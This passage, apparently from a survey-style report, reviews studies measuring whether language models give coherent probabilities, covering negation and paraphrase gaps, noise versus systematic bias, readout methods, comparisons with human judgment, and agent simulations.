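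Miscounting could explain the last two results. Supplying the totals saves the model from counting, while the instructions make it count separately in every session. Asking the model to use judgment might also lead it to adjust differently each time. Andrews and Sarkar did not test these explanations.

They then added short personal remarks to the prompt, and most of the seven they tried raised incoherence significantly. These included "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" and a remark about having had coffee that morning. Incoherence rose most when the user said they felt optimistic or had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Irrelevant details increased incoherence by up to a factor of ten.

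A number such as 70% could create a negation gap by pulling both answers towards it. Suppose a model would otherwise give 0.30 to an event and 0.70 to its complement. If it moves each answer a tenth of the way towards 0.70, it gives 0.34 and 0.70, which add up to 1.04. Moving both answers a fraction w of the way towards a number a adds w(2a − 1) to their sum, so the sum would not change if the number were 50%. The published results combine all the relations among the events, so they do not show whether this happened.

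The gut-feeling remark is a less convincing test than the remark about the phone battery, because a phone's battery level is not evidence for either the event or its complement. The user's gut feeling supports the event in one session and the complement in the other. A forecaster that gives any weight to the user's opinion therefore has different evidence in each session and could reasonably raise both probabilities.

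### Averaging repeated answers

Averaging up to five answers to each question made GPT-OSS-120B only slightly more coherent, because 95% of its answers were identical across all five passes, leaving little random variation to remove. The guaranteed profit from averaged answers can never exceed the mean guaranteed profit from the separate passes.

Averaging helped more in a test of a forecaster that searches the web. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 access to news search and tested it on 1,587 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public datasets. Averaging ten runs per question improved the Brier score by 6.6% and reduced violations of the sum-to-one rule by 42% across complement pairs and larger sets of mutually exclusive outcomes combined. Averaging may have helped more here because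 separate runs found different articles and so varied more, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

Without averaging, GPT-5.1 had a mean squared negation gap of 0.077 on the prediction-market questions and 0.016 on the dataset questions. The mean gaps can be no larger than the square roots of these figures, 0.28 and 0.13, because squaring gives more weight to large errors. The 0.077 could come from a gap of 0.28 on every pair, or from a gap close to 1 on 8% of pairs and no gap on the rest. Misread negations could produce the second pattern, as they did with GPT-3.5-turbo, but Yuan and colleagues don't report how the gaps were distributed across pairs.

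Faulty question pairs are unlikely to be the main cause. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the complements, a model screened them, and Yuan and colleagues found no mistakes in the 50 they checked by hand. Even on the dataset questions, GPT-5.1's squared gaps were far larger than GPT-OSS-120B's could have been on stock returns, given its results there. Near-perfect coherence on one narrow set of numerical questions is therefore poor evidence that a forecaster researching events in the news will be coherent.

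### Does longer reasoning help?

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared coherence with the amount of reasoning in seven newer models. The test used the law of total probability, which relates the probability of an event to its probability under each possible explanation. In one example, a newspaper has reported on whether a textile plant will close. The chance that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must therefore be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

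Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate session and compared the model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The table gives the difference in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Near 50%, a difference of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The last column estimates how much of the difference remains after removing variation between three wordings of the same questions.

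| Model | Reasoning tokens per answer | Mean difference | Persistent difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 400 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 500 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1,100 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,400 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 6,700 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.7 | 7,200 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 16,900 | 0.15 | 0.27 |

The two models that reasoned least were the most coherent, and the one that reasoned most still had a large persistent difference. Because the models differ in many other ways, Potash also measured the correlation between reasoning length and the size of the difference within each model, across the three wordings of the same question. The seven correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, and none was statistically distinguishable from zero.

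This is limited evidence against simply letting a model reason for longer. The comparison within models covered only 83 cases per model, and Potash did not compare any model's coherence at two reasoning settings. Every model also reasoned to some extent before answering, so the experiment did not test whether some reasoning is better than none.

Potash also checked whether probabilities that should add up to one did so. The median deviation was between 0.000 and 0.020 for each of the seven models. This is the closest result here to a measure of the negation gap for models as recent as Claude Opus 5.5, but it combines complement pairs with other sets of alternatives. The median can also be small even if a minority of errors are large. The questions included the records needed to answer them, so the models did not have to find evidence themselves.

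## Random noise or systematic bias: repeated judgments and the comparison with people

A model that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.7 to its complement may give the same numbers every time it is asked, or its answers may vary. Averaging repeated answers removes the inconsistency only if they vary at random around probabilities that sum to 1.

Suppose a forecaster answers 0.2 or 0.8 with equal chance whenever someone asks for the probability of an event, and independently does the same for the complement. Both answers average 0.5, so the averages sum to 1, as they should. But if a user asks each question only once, the answers sum to 0.4 a quarter of the time, 1.0 half the time and 1.6 a quarter of the time, so the sum differs from 1 by 0.3 on average. A forecaster that always answers 0.65 to both questions has the same average difference, and averaging repeated answers does not reduce it.

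A tester cannot tell from the mean signed gap over many questions whether a forecaster's errors are random or systematic, because systematic errors in opposite directions also cancel out. To measure randomness, the tester has to ask the same question more than once.

### Estimating the noise floor

Li, He and Li (2026) tested two systems in *Beyond Calibration*. Jev, from TypeSafe, returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B is a language model with downloadable weights. Each of the 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked whether it applied and, in a separate request, whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of questions.

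The noise floor is the gap that random variation would produce in an otherwise coherent forecaster. Li and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Ask both questions twice. Call the answers s₁ and s₂ for the statement and n₁ and n₂ for its negation.
2. Calculate (s₁ − s₂) + (n₁ − n₂). A steady lean affects both rounds equally and cancels, so only noise remains.
3. Take the absolute value and divide it by √2. The difference between two rounds contains the noise of both, and two independent rounds of noise have √2 times the spread of one.
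4. Average the result over all pairs.

The correction is exact if the noise follows a normal distribution and approximate otherwise. For the forecaster that answers 0.2 or 0.8 at random, it would give a floor of about 0.32 instead of the true 0.30.

Jev had a mean negation gap of 0.064 and a noise floor of 0.013. Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities had a mean gap of 0.293 and a floor of 0.006, although that floor comes from repeats of only 20 items. Randomness therefore explains little of either gap. Subtracting the floor from the gap would overstate the contribution of noise, because noise around a consistent bias makes some gaps larger and others smaller. When Li and colleagues averaged Jev's two answers to each question, its mean gap fell only to 0.063. If the whole gap had been noise, it would have fallen to about 0.045.

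Jev's mean signed gap was +0.054, so most of its gap came from a bias towards "yes". Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities were biased towards "no", with a mean signed gap of −0.264.

### Repeated judgments from four models

Psychologists had developed tests to separate noise from bias in people's probability judgments. Zhu and Griffiths applied these tests to language models in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and the 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2, and told each model to reply with only a number.

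They used 24 pairs of events. Twelve pairs were about the weather, such as whether a randomly selected day in England in 2025 would be rainy and whether it would be cold. The other twelve were about politics and society, such as whether Britain would have left the European Union by 2025 and whether Greece would have. For each pair, they asked for the probabilities of A, B, A and B, A or B, A without B, and B without A. They did not ask for the probability of "not A" alone, so their results don't measure the negation gap.

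They combined the answers into eight expressions that equal zero for any coherent forecaster. One of them contains no negated event:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

The other seven all contain A without B, B without A, or both. For example:

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

People's average error on such questions depends on how many terms have plus and minus signs. It is close to zero when there are as many pluses as minuses, positive when there is one extra plus, and about twice as large when there are two. Zhu and Griffiths found the same relationship in all four models. Within each family, the larger model's errors were smaller.

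This regularity is evidence of a systematic pull towards the middle of the scale. In the most extreme case, a forecaster would answer 0.5 to every question, which would produce errors of 0, 0.5 and 1. Purely random errors around coherent estimates would average zero in all eight expressions.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked every question five times at temperature 1. Answers varied most for events with an average near 0.5 and least for events near 0 or 1, so a graph of variance against the mean looks like an upside-down U. People's repeated judgments show the same pattern. Part of this pattern arises because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1, so the variance of answers with mean m cannot exceed m(1 − m), which is small when m is near 0 or 1. Five repeats give only a rough estimate of each question's variance. The larger models varied less, which fits their smaller errors on the eight expressions.

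### Two models of human judgment

Zhu and Griffiths considered two psychological explanations for these patterns. In the "probability theory plus noise" model of Fintan Costello and Paul Watts, a person recalls past cases and counts how many of them include the event, but misreads each case with probability d. If the event has an underlying probability P in that person's memory, the expected judgment is

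(1 − d)P + d(1 − P) = (1 − 2d)P + d.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, proposed that people read their mental samples correctly but adjust for having so few. Their example is a person at a village fair who wonders how likely a throw is to hit a coconut and remembers one throw, which hit. The proportion of hits is 1, but certainty would be unreasonable after a single throw. The Bayesian sampler adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the count, where β is the strength of a symmetric prior. With β = 1, the estimate becomes (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or two thirds. With N samples, the expected judgment is

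(NP + β)/(N + 2β).

The two formulas give the same result whenever d = β/(N + 2β). Eight samples with β = 1, for instance, correspond to a misreading rate of 0.1. If P is 0.9, both models then predict an average judgment of 0.82 for the event. For the complement, whose underlying probability is 0.1, they predict 0.18. The two judgments are less extreme than they should be, but they still add up to one. This holds for every P and d:

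[(1 − 2d)P + d] + [(1 − 2d)(1 − P) + d] = (1 − 2d) + 2d = 1.

In the eight expressions that Zhu and Griffiths used, the underlying probabilities cancel, and each judgment adds or subtracts d, depending on its sign. An expression with one more plus sign than minus signs therefore has an error of d, and one with two more has an error of 2d. A forecaster can have large errors on these expressions and still give an event and its complement probabilities that sum to one on average.

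Neither model can explain paired reports that keep summing to, say, 1.18 however often the tester repeats the questions. A lasting gap in one direction requires an error that favours one answer. Suppose a forecaster misreads 15% of "yes" cases as "no" but only 5% of "no" cases as "yes". Its average answers for an event and its complement will sum to 0.90. If the two rates are swapped, they will sum to 1.10. Overlooking the word "not", as GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes did in 2023, also produces a lasting gap, but its sign depends on the question. A forecaster that answers 0.1 to both versions gives a sum of 0.2, while one that answers 0.9 to both gives 1.8.

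Single answers can still be incoherent under both models, because a person who answers two questions at different times will recall or imagine different cases. With eight samples, β = 1 and P = 0.9, the Bayesian sampler's single answers have an average negation gap of about 0.09, even though the gap between its mean answers is zero. An unsigned gap of that size is therefore not evidence of systematic bias unless the tester also has repeated answers or a signed average. Zhu and colleagues regard the incoherence as a trade-off for greater accuracy, since estimates adjusted towards the middle are usually closer to the truth when the sample is small.

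Zhu and Griffiths favour the Bayesian sampler as an account of language models. They argue that predicting the next token can be written as Bayesian inference about a hidden quantity, in this case the probability of the event. The derivation assumes that the order of the data does not matter, which they acknowledge may not strictly hold for tokens. Their measurements fit both accounts equally well. Conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day, can distinguish the two. Zhu and colleagues used them for that purpose with human participants, but Zhu and Griffiths did not ask the language models for any. Their results are good evidence that estimates from four older models, which answered without reasoning, are pulled towards 0.5, but much weaker evidence about the cause.

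### Support theory

If a person separately judges the probabilities of k outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, the same algebra shows that both models predict an average total of 1 + (k − 2)d. With d = 0.1, the average total is 1 for two outcomes, but 1.1 for three and 1.3 for five.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described this pattern in people in 1994, in their support theory. The theory predicts that the probabilities people give to an event and its complement sum to about one, while those they give to three or more mutually exclusive and exhaustive outcomes sum to more than one. It also predicts that people will give an event a higher probability when its description lists its parts, so that "a tax, corporate, patent or other type of lawyer" seems more likely than "a lawyer".

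Li and colleagues checked two of these predictions. Jev's probabilities for the three labels summed to 1.14 on average, above 1 as the theory predicts for people, whereas Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities summed to 0.71. To test the prediction about listing parts, they compared "not X" with "either Y or Z", which mean the same when exactly one of three labels applies. The theory predicts that people will give "either Y or Z" a higher probability, but both systems gave it a lower one, by 0.050 for Jev and 0.063 for Qwen3.8-27B.

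The claim that human complements sum to one also needs some qualification. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* reports that most studies of people's judgments of complements have found totals below one. In one earlier set of conditional probability judgments, the mean total was 0.916. Symmetric noise would not easily explain a mean about 0.08 below one, so people may have a modest bias of their own, at least on that kind of question.

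### GPT-5 beside human judges

*Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with 553 Americans from an earlier experiment, run shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each participant had judged how likely Donald Trump and Joe Biden were to win each of three states, and how likely combinations were, such as Biden winning both Ohio and Missouri. For each participant, the researchers ran one GPT-5 session with the same 78 questions. They told the model to answer as a person of that participant's age, sex, education and home state, and as if the election result were not yet known.

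The mean negation gap was 0.248 for people and 0.00004 for GPT-5. GPT-5 answered in whole percentages, so any pair that did not sum to 100% had a gap of at least 0.01. The average of 0.00004 therefore means that at most about seven of the 1,659 pairs did not sum to 100%.

GPT-5 did not achieve this by answering 50% to everything, since its average probability for Trump was 84 points higher than Biden's in Montana and 39 points lower in Michigan. Knowledge of the 2020 result does not seem to explain it either. When Imannezhad and colleagues asked 100 of the simulated participants about unnamed Democratic and Republican candidates in 2028, they found no significant difference in how closely complements summed to one.

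However, the design made the test easier than if two separate users had asked the questions. GPT-5's context included its seven most recent questions and answers, and the six questions about single states came first. The context for the second question of a pair therefore always included the answer to the first, which GPT-5 could subtract from 100. Imannezhad and colleagues expect the length of this memory to have only a minor influence, but they did not vary it. Andrews and Sarkar found that GPT-OSS-120B became more coherent when it received an event and its complement in one query, which suggests that the influence could be large.

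This experiment also never required GPT-5 to interpret the word "not", because the questions asked whether Trump would win a state and whether Biden would win it. These outcomes are not exact complements, since there is a tiny chance that another candidate wins.

GPT-5 made more errors on other rules. In 18.8% of its judgments about two events both happening, it gave the combination a higher probability than one of the events alone, which is incoherent. People did this in 58.5% of their judgments. GPT-5 no longer had access to its answers about single states when most of these questions came up, which may partly explain its errors.

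The comparison with people is fairer than the comparison with other language model experiments because the participants also judged both candidates in the same block of questions. Their answers were still off by 0.248 on average, but they answered each question only once, so that figure combines random noise with any systematic bias. Li and colleagues cite the GPT-5 result as a sign that larger models or models that reason may be more coherent than Qwen3.8-27B. The result is consistent with that, but an experiment with separate sessions and explicitly negated questions would provide much stronger evidence.

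### Are "likely" and "unlikely" opposites?

Systematic bias could also come from the words a model uses for uncertainty. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate eleven expressions from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the results with averages that earlier researchers had compiled from 20 studies of people. If two opposite words are symmetric on the scale, their numbers should sum to 100.

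| Pair of words | Mean sum, models | Mean sum, people |
|---|---|---|
| impossible / certain | 99.9 | 98 |
| very unlikely / very likely | 95.7 | 93 |
| unlikely / likely | 95.7 | 85 |
| improbable / probable | 91.3 | 84 |

The totals for both models and people were below 100 for every pair, and people's were lower. These are averages over many answers, so random variation is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The models varied considerably among themselves, though, with a standard deviation of about 7 points for "improbable" and "probable".

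These totals concern the meanings of words, and a total below 100 is not incoherent, because an event with a 50% chance is neither "likely" nor "unlikely". But a forecaster that chose a word first and then converted it to a number could still give incoherent probabilities. If it judged an event unlikely and wrote 20%, then judged the complement likely and wrote 76%, its answers would sum to 96% every time. Petridis and colleagues did not ask about real events, so whether models do this remains untested.

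### Rewording compared with asking again

The paraphrase gap could also come from either random noise or systematic bias. In the 2023 control with GPT-3.5-turbo, rewording produced large differences about five times as often as repetition did. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with four other models, including GPT-4o and Qwen-3 8B, on three benchmarks of factual and mathematical questions.

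They wrote each of about 400 questions in seven equivalent ways and collected five answers to every version at temperature 0.7. They then calculated how often two answers disagreed, with one right and the other wrong. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than repeated answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. In the one exception, the model answered only about 1% of the questions correctly, so few pairs of answers could disagree.

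A tester who repeats one wording will tend to overestimate a model's reliability. Faghih and colleagues found that the chance of getting five correct answers out of five was up to 11.3 percentage points lower when the attempts used five different wordings instead of one.

These results concern answers rather than probabilities, so they cannot be converted into paraphrase gaps. A forecaster that moves from 0.51 to 0.49 when a question is reworded would change its answer from "yes" to "no", while one that moves from 0.95 to 0.60 would answer "yes" both times despite a paraphrase gap of 0.35.

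## How the method of reading out a probability changes the gap

A model's negation gap depends partly on how the tester obtains the probabilities. When Li and colleagues asked Qwen3.8-27B to write its probabilities as numbers, its mean gap was 0.122, compared with 0.293 for its first-token probabilities, and the errors tended to go in the opposite direction. Jev's mean gap was 0.064.

### The questions and the readouts

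The questions are about texts supplied with them, not future events. One hundred of the 160 items come from ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences. The label is "entailment" if the first sentence guarantees that the second is true, "contradiction" if it guarantees that the second is false, and "neutral" otherwise. One pair has a sentence about getting emergency doctors to feel responsible for addressing substance abuse, followed by the claim that routine screening has no impact on preventing it. Sixty people chose contradiction, 37 chose neutral and 3 chose entailment.

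The other 60 items come from PubMedQA, a dataset of biomedical research questions. The model reads passages from a paper, excluding its conclusion, and judges whether they support "yes", support "no" or leave the answer uncertain. Li and colleagues renamed these labels "affirmative", "negative" and "inconclusive" to avoid questions such as "Is the label not no?"

Every question began with definitions of the three labels and a statement that exactly one applies. For each label X, Li and colleagues asked in separate requests whether it was true that the label is X, that it is not X, and that it is one of the other two labels, Y or Z. They also asked once per item which label applies.

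Qwen3.8-27B ran with its reasoning mode off throughout the experiment. For the first-token readout, the model was instructed to answer with one word, yes or no. For the verbalized readout, it was instructed to reply only with probabilities for "yes" and "no" in JSON, a structured text format. The two methods therefore differ in their instructions as well as in where the number comes from, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

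*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes Jev as a model for decisions inside software. The user supplies a text and questions, and defines the possible answers in advance. Almeida, who founded TypeSafe, calls the training method "Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions". TypeSafe has not published the model's architecture, so it is hard to tell what causes Jev's results.

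### Errors in opposite directions

In this table, a probability above 0.5 counts as "yes" and one below 0.5 as "no".

| Readout | Mean negation gap | Mean signed gap | Pairs with a gap above 0.1 | "Yes" to both | "No" to both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, first-token | 0.293 | −0.264 | 66.5% | 4 | 196 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized | 0.122 | +0.054 | 11.9% | 47 | 10 |
| Jev | 0.064 | +0.054 | 19.0% | 31 | 1 |

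A program that accepted any statement with a first-token probability above 0.5 would reject both the statement and its negation in 196 of the 480 pairs.

The first-token gaps were largest for entailment. On average, Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 0.11 to "the label is entailment" and 0.42 to "the label is not entailment". These add up to 0.53, so the signed gap is −0.47.

A bias towards answering "no" could produce these numbers. Suppose the model would otherwise give entailment a probability of 0.29, and the bias divides the odds of "yes" by 3.35 in both prompts. The probability of entailment would then fall from 0.29 to 0.11, and the probability of its complement from 0.71 to 0.42. However, the mean signed gap was only −0.04 for the label "negative", so a fixed bias towards "no" is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

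The verbalized answers had fewer large gaps, but those gaps were very large. Qwen3.8-27B wrote only eight distinct numbers in 960 answers, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. A pair has no gap if the statement gets 0.95 and its negation gets 0.05, but the gap is 0.90 if both get 0.95. Gaps exceeded 0.1 in 57 pairs (11.9%). The model also answered "yes" to both questions or "no" to both in 57 pairs, so these are probably the same pairs. If each had a gap of 0.90, they would account for 0.107 of the mean gap of 0.122. GPT-3.5-turbo's misread negations had a similar effect in 2023.

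Jev had gaps above 0.1 more often than Qwen3.8-27B's verbalized readout, but its gaps above 0.1 were usually smaller. Someone who needed only a yes or no would get contradictory answers on 32 pairs from Jev and on 57 from the verbalized readout.

Verbalized probabilities can be less well calibrated despite their smaller gap. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) compared the two methods on Gemma4-8B, using sentence pairs designed to mislead models that rely on overlapping words. The calibration error was 0.378 for answers in JSON and 0.144 for single-token probabilities. This does not contradict Li and colleagues, because the model and task were different, but it is a reason to check calibration before choosing a readout for its coherence.

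### How much depends on the word "not"

Since exactly one of the three labels applies, a coherent forecaster's probabilities for the three labels must average 1/3 on every item. Its probabilities for the three complements must average 2/3. Li and colleagues used these targets to find which questions caused the gaps. Adding their reported deviations to the targets gives these averages:

| Statement | Coherent average | Qwen3.8-27B, first-token | Qwen3.8-27B, verbalized | Jev |
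|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label is X | 0.333 | 0.238 | 0.342 | 0.380 |
| The label is not X | 0.667 | 0.498 | 0.713 | 0.674 |
| The label is either Y or Z | 0.667 | 0.435 | not asked | 0.624 |

Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities were too low for all three kinds of statement. They fell furthest below the target for "either Y or Z", which does not contain "not", so a failure to register "not" cannot be the whole cause of the gap.

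Part of the shortfall for "either Y or Z" may come from the readout. On 29.8% of these questions, "yes" and "no" together received less than 0.8 of the first-token probability, so the estimate used a smaller share of the model's prediction. When Li and colleagues excluded such cases, the mean gap between a label and its "either Y or Z" complement fell from 0.343 to 0.278, which is still large. This problem was rare on the other questions, and excluding the affected pairs barely changed the main result of 0.293.

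Double negatives do not explain the gap either. The labels "contradiction" and "negative" already denote that something is false, so a model might misread "not contradiction". But Qwen3.8-27B had its smallest first-token gaps on these two labels, 0.105 and 0.114. Excluding these labels raised its mean gap to 0.385 and lowered Jev's slightly to 0.057.

Jev and the verbalized readout have the same mean signed gap, +0.054, for different reasons. Qwen3.8-27B's verbalized probabilities were about right for single labels but too high for their negations, whereas Jev's were too high for single labels, by 0.047 on average, and about right for the negations.

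Jev's excess grows with the number of labels, which is why its three label probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. The total exceeded 1 on 159 of the 160 items. Jev's probability for "either Y or Z" averaged 0.62, although its separate probabilities for Y and Z added up to 0.76. *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev* (2026) found a similar pattern when it split each category in two. For every category, Jev's probability was on average lower than the sum of its probabilities for the two parts.

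Asking Jev which label applies avoids this problem, because the probabilities it returns for that question always add up to 1. But these probabilities differed from its yes-or-no probabilities for the same labels by 0.091 on average. Rescaling the yes-or-no probabilities to add up to 1 did not reduce the difference, which was then 0.096. Someone who tunes a decision threshold on one kind of question should therefore not reuse it on the other, and Li and colleagues note that TypeSafe gives the same advice.

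Ordinary evaluations can miss these errors. A calibration test in which Jev only chose among the labels would not detect its excess on yes-or-no questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an independent evaluation in which Jev's choice probabilities were well calibrated but its yes-or-no probabilities needed a tuned threshold. On a dataset of unfair terms of service, tuning the threshold raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, from 0.50 to 0.75. *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, by Matta, Naphade and Zou, reports more generally that widely used ways of estimating a language model's confidence appear well calibrated but violate coherence.

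### Confidence as a confound

Even serious errors near 0 and 1 produce only a small negation gap, so a confident forecaster can look more coherent than it is. The difference between Jev and Qwen3.8-27B could therefore be due to one giving more extreme answers.

Li and colleagues compared the two systems on the 253 pairs where their probabilities for the original statement differed by at most 0.10. The mean gap was 0.028 for Jev and 0.257 for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token readout. On the 191 pairs where both systems gave the statement a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, which leaves more room for error, the gaps were 0.099 and 0.332. The difference between the systems was about 0.23 in both comparisons, the same as on the full set.

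Li and colleagues also measured the gaps in log-odds, which give more weight to errors near 0 and 1. The log-odds of a coherent pair add up to zero, and the mean distance of the sum from zero was 0.41 for Jev and 2.15 for the first-token readout. This check is less reliable than the matched comparison because log-odds become infinite at 0 and 1, so they had to limit the probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. About 18% of Qwen3.8-27B's answers were at one of those limits. With limits of 0.05 and 0.95, the difference between the systems fell from 1.74 to 1.24.

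Random variation does not explain the difference either, since both systems' noise floors were far below their gaps.

Jev's gap was largest when its probabilities were near the middle of the scale. The mean gap was 0.142 for statements it rated between 0.3 and 0.7, compared with 0.018 for those it rated at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Nearly all of the mid-range gap came from a bias towards "yes". Some of the difference arises because there is less room for a gap near the ends of the scale, but the gap in log-odds also fell, from 0.64 to 0.24.

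*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) used Jev to grade other models' answers and found that Jev's mistakes were also concentrated where its confidence was low. When its confidence was at least 0.9, its error rate was 2.1% on one benchmark and 6.5% on another. Sending Jev's low-confidence cases to a person or a stronger model would probably avoid most of its large negation gaps and many of its mistakes.

The same policy would help much less with Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities. The mean gap was 0.296 for the least confident answers and 0.272 for the most confident. In many of the confident cases, the model gave a probability near 0 that the label was X but well below 1 that it was not X.

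On ChaosNLI, the gaps from that readout tended to be larger when the 100 people were more divided over the label, with a correlation of 0.45. For Jev, the correlation was 0.08, indistinguishable from zero. The two systems mostly agreed on which labels were likely, but their large gaps occurred mostly on different items.

### Does returning a probability directly help?

Despite Jev's smaller gap, results from open models that imitate it are evidence that a model built to return probabilities is not necessarily more coherent than one built to write text. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) reports that when "Is it false that" was added to the start of a yes-or-no question, one of the imitations, LAYA-TD, returned almost the same probability as before. This reversed its implied answer to the original question on 98% of items. An instruction to pay attention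 to the negation did not help. Probabilities read from the answer tokens of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, led to a reversal on 80% of items, which is also very poor but better than any of the imitations.

*JevBench* (2026) found a similar problem across models of Jev's type. In 87% of the 468 failed tests that used a fixed template for the negation, the probabilities for the original and negated questions were both above or both below one half. When the negations were phrased more naturally, this happened in 51% of failures. Jev probably did better in Li and colleagues' test because of something other than the form of its output, such as its training.

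Their comparison is also narrow. They tested one open model with its reasoning turned off, and their study is a preprint with 160 items in two subject areas. A larger model, or one that reasoned before answering, might have had a smaller gap than Jev. Jev's gap was 0.080 in one area (ChaosNLI) and 0.036 in the other (PubMedQA).

Earlier audits found similar variation. Li and colleagues cite one with a mean negation gap of 0.045 on 48 examples of judging and another with a gap of 0.016 on sorting texts by topic. In a third, the sums of Jev's complementary probabilities ranged from 0.71 to 1.42. The largest audit, Jevify, used 4,749 groups of related questions and measured the guaranteed loss that a bettor could impose on each system. That loss was 0.081 for Jev and between 0.141 and 0.205 for open language models without further training. This ordering matches Li and colleagues' result, although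 the measure also covers relations other than negation.

Li and colleagues tested version 1.13 of Jev. TypeSafe AI's release announcement, *Jev*, describes version 1.14 as a set of small improvements and does not mention coherence between questions.

Asking related questions together did not make Jev more coherent. When Li and colleagues put all ten questions about an item in one request, Jev's mean negation gap stayed at 0.064, and its answers changed no more than they did between repeats of the same request. But GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked it about all their events in one query. Jev probably did not improve because it produces all its answers in parallel and so has no earlier answer to subtract from 1.

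Combining questions can do harm in other models of this type. Delaunay found that it reversed between 11.7% and 22.4% of yes-or-no answers from Tev1-0.8B, which has 0.8 billion parameters, but at most 0.2% of those from the 4-billion-parameter version.

### Two wordings of the same complement

Because exactly one of the three labels is correct, "the label is not X" and "the label is either Y or Z" are true in the same cases, so the difference between a system's answers to them is a paraphrase gap. This gap averaged 0.060 for Jev and 0.106 for Qwen3.8-27B's first-token readout. The paraphrase is unusually demanding because the reader must apply the one-correct-label rule to see that the statements are equivalent.

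Jev's paraphrase gap of 0.060 is almost as large as its negation gap of 0.064, so some of the negation gap may come from a general sensitivity to wording rather than negation itself. This explanation is less convincing for Qwen3.8-27B, whose first-token negation gap is nearly three times its paraphrase gap.

Li and colleagues used only one wording for each kind of statement, so they could not measure how much paraphrasing "the label is X" would have changed the answers. The audit that found a negation gap of 0.016 also tested paraphrases, and there Jev's negation gap was no larger than its paraphrase gap.

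## Negation compared with rewording under matched conditions

Testing whether negating a question changes a model's answer more than rewording it does requires measuring the negation gap and the paraphrase gap on the same questions, with the same settings and on the same scale. Imel and Qi (2026) did this in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* with three open models of 3 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The negation gap was two to ten times as large as the paraphrase gap.

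The models played people in a simulated social network, a kind of simulation researchers use to study how opinions spread. Each agent starts with a probability that some claim is true. In every round, it receives its own previous probability and those of its neighbours, then reports a new one. If an agent's answers depend on whether the claim is worded as a statement or as its opposite, the outcome of the simulation may depend on that choice too.

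### Reversing the whole prompt

Replacing the claim with its complement is not enough for this test, because the prompt also contains probabilities for the claim. An agent that gives a token a 0.25 chance of being red should give it a 0.75 chance of being blue. Imel and Qi therefore replaced every probability p in the prompt with 1 − p, as in this pair:

| Part of the prompt | First version | Second version |
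|---|---|---|
| Claim | The token is red | The token is blue |
| Agent's previous probability | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Neighbours' probabilities | 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Evidence, when shown | An exact record that the token is red | The same record |

Both versions also state that the box contains exactly one token, either red or blue. They describe the same situation, so the two answers should sum to one.

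Agents can weigh their neighbours' answers in different ways and still pass the test. An agent that averages its own probability with its neighbours' mean reports (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 in the first version and (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 0.625 in the second. These sum to one, so it passes. An agent that ignores its neighbours and repeats its previous answer also passes, as does one that looks only at the record and answers 1 and 0.

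### Simulation states and real claims

Imel and Qi first used Qwen3-4B to simulate twelve people on a fictional campus. They saved 2,304 of the agents' states and presented each one to the model again in reversed form. The paired answers summed to 1.18 on average. The mean negation gap was 0.19, barely more than the average surplus of 0.18, so nearly all of the gap came from sums above one.

When Imel and Qi added the official source text about the claim to the prompt, the average sum fell to 0.89. The sign of the gap therefore depended on what else was in the prompt, rather than reflecting a fixed bias towards calling claims true.

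They then tested Qwen3-4B on 48 claims from AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with evidence from the web, and wrote the negations themselves. The sums averaged 1.19, and the mean gap was 0.33. For the 24 claims labelled as supported by the evidence, the average sum was 1.35. For the 24 labelled as refuted, it was 1.02 because sums above and below one cancelled, but the mean gap was still 0.29.

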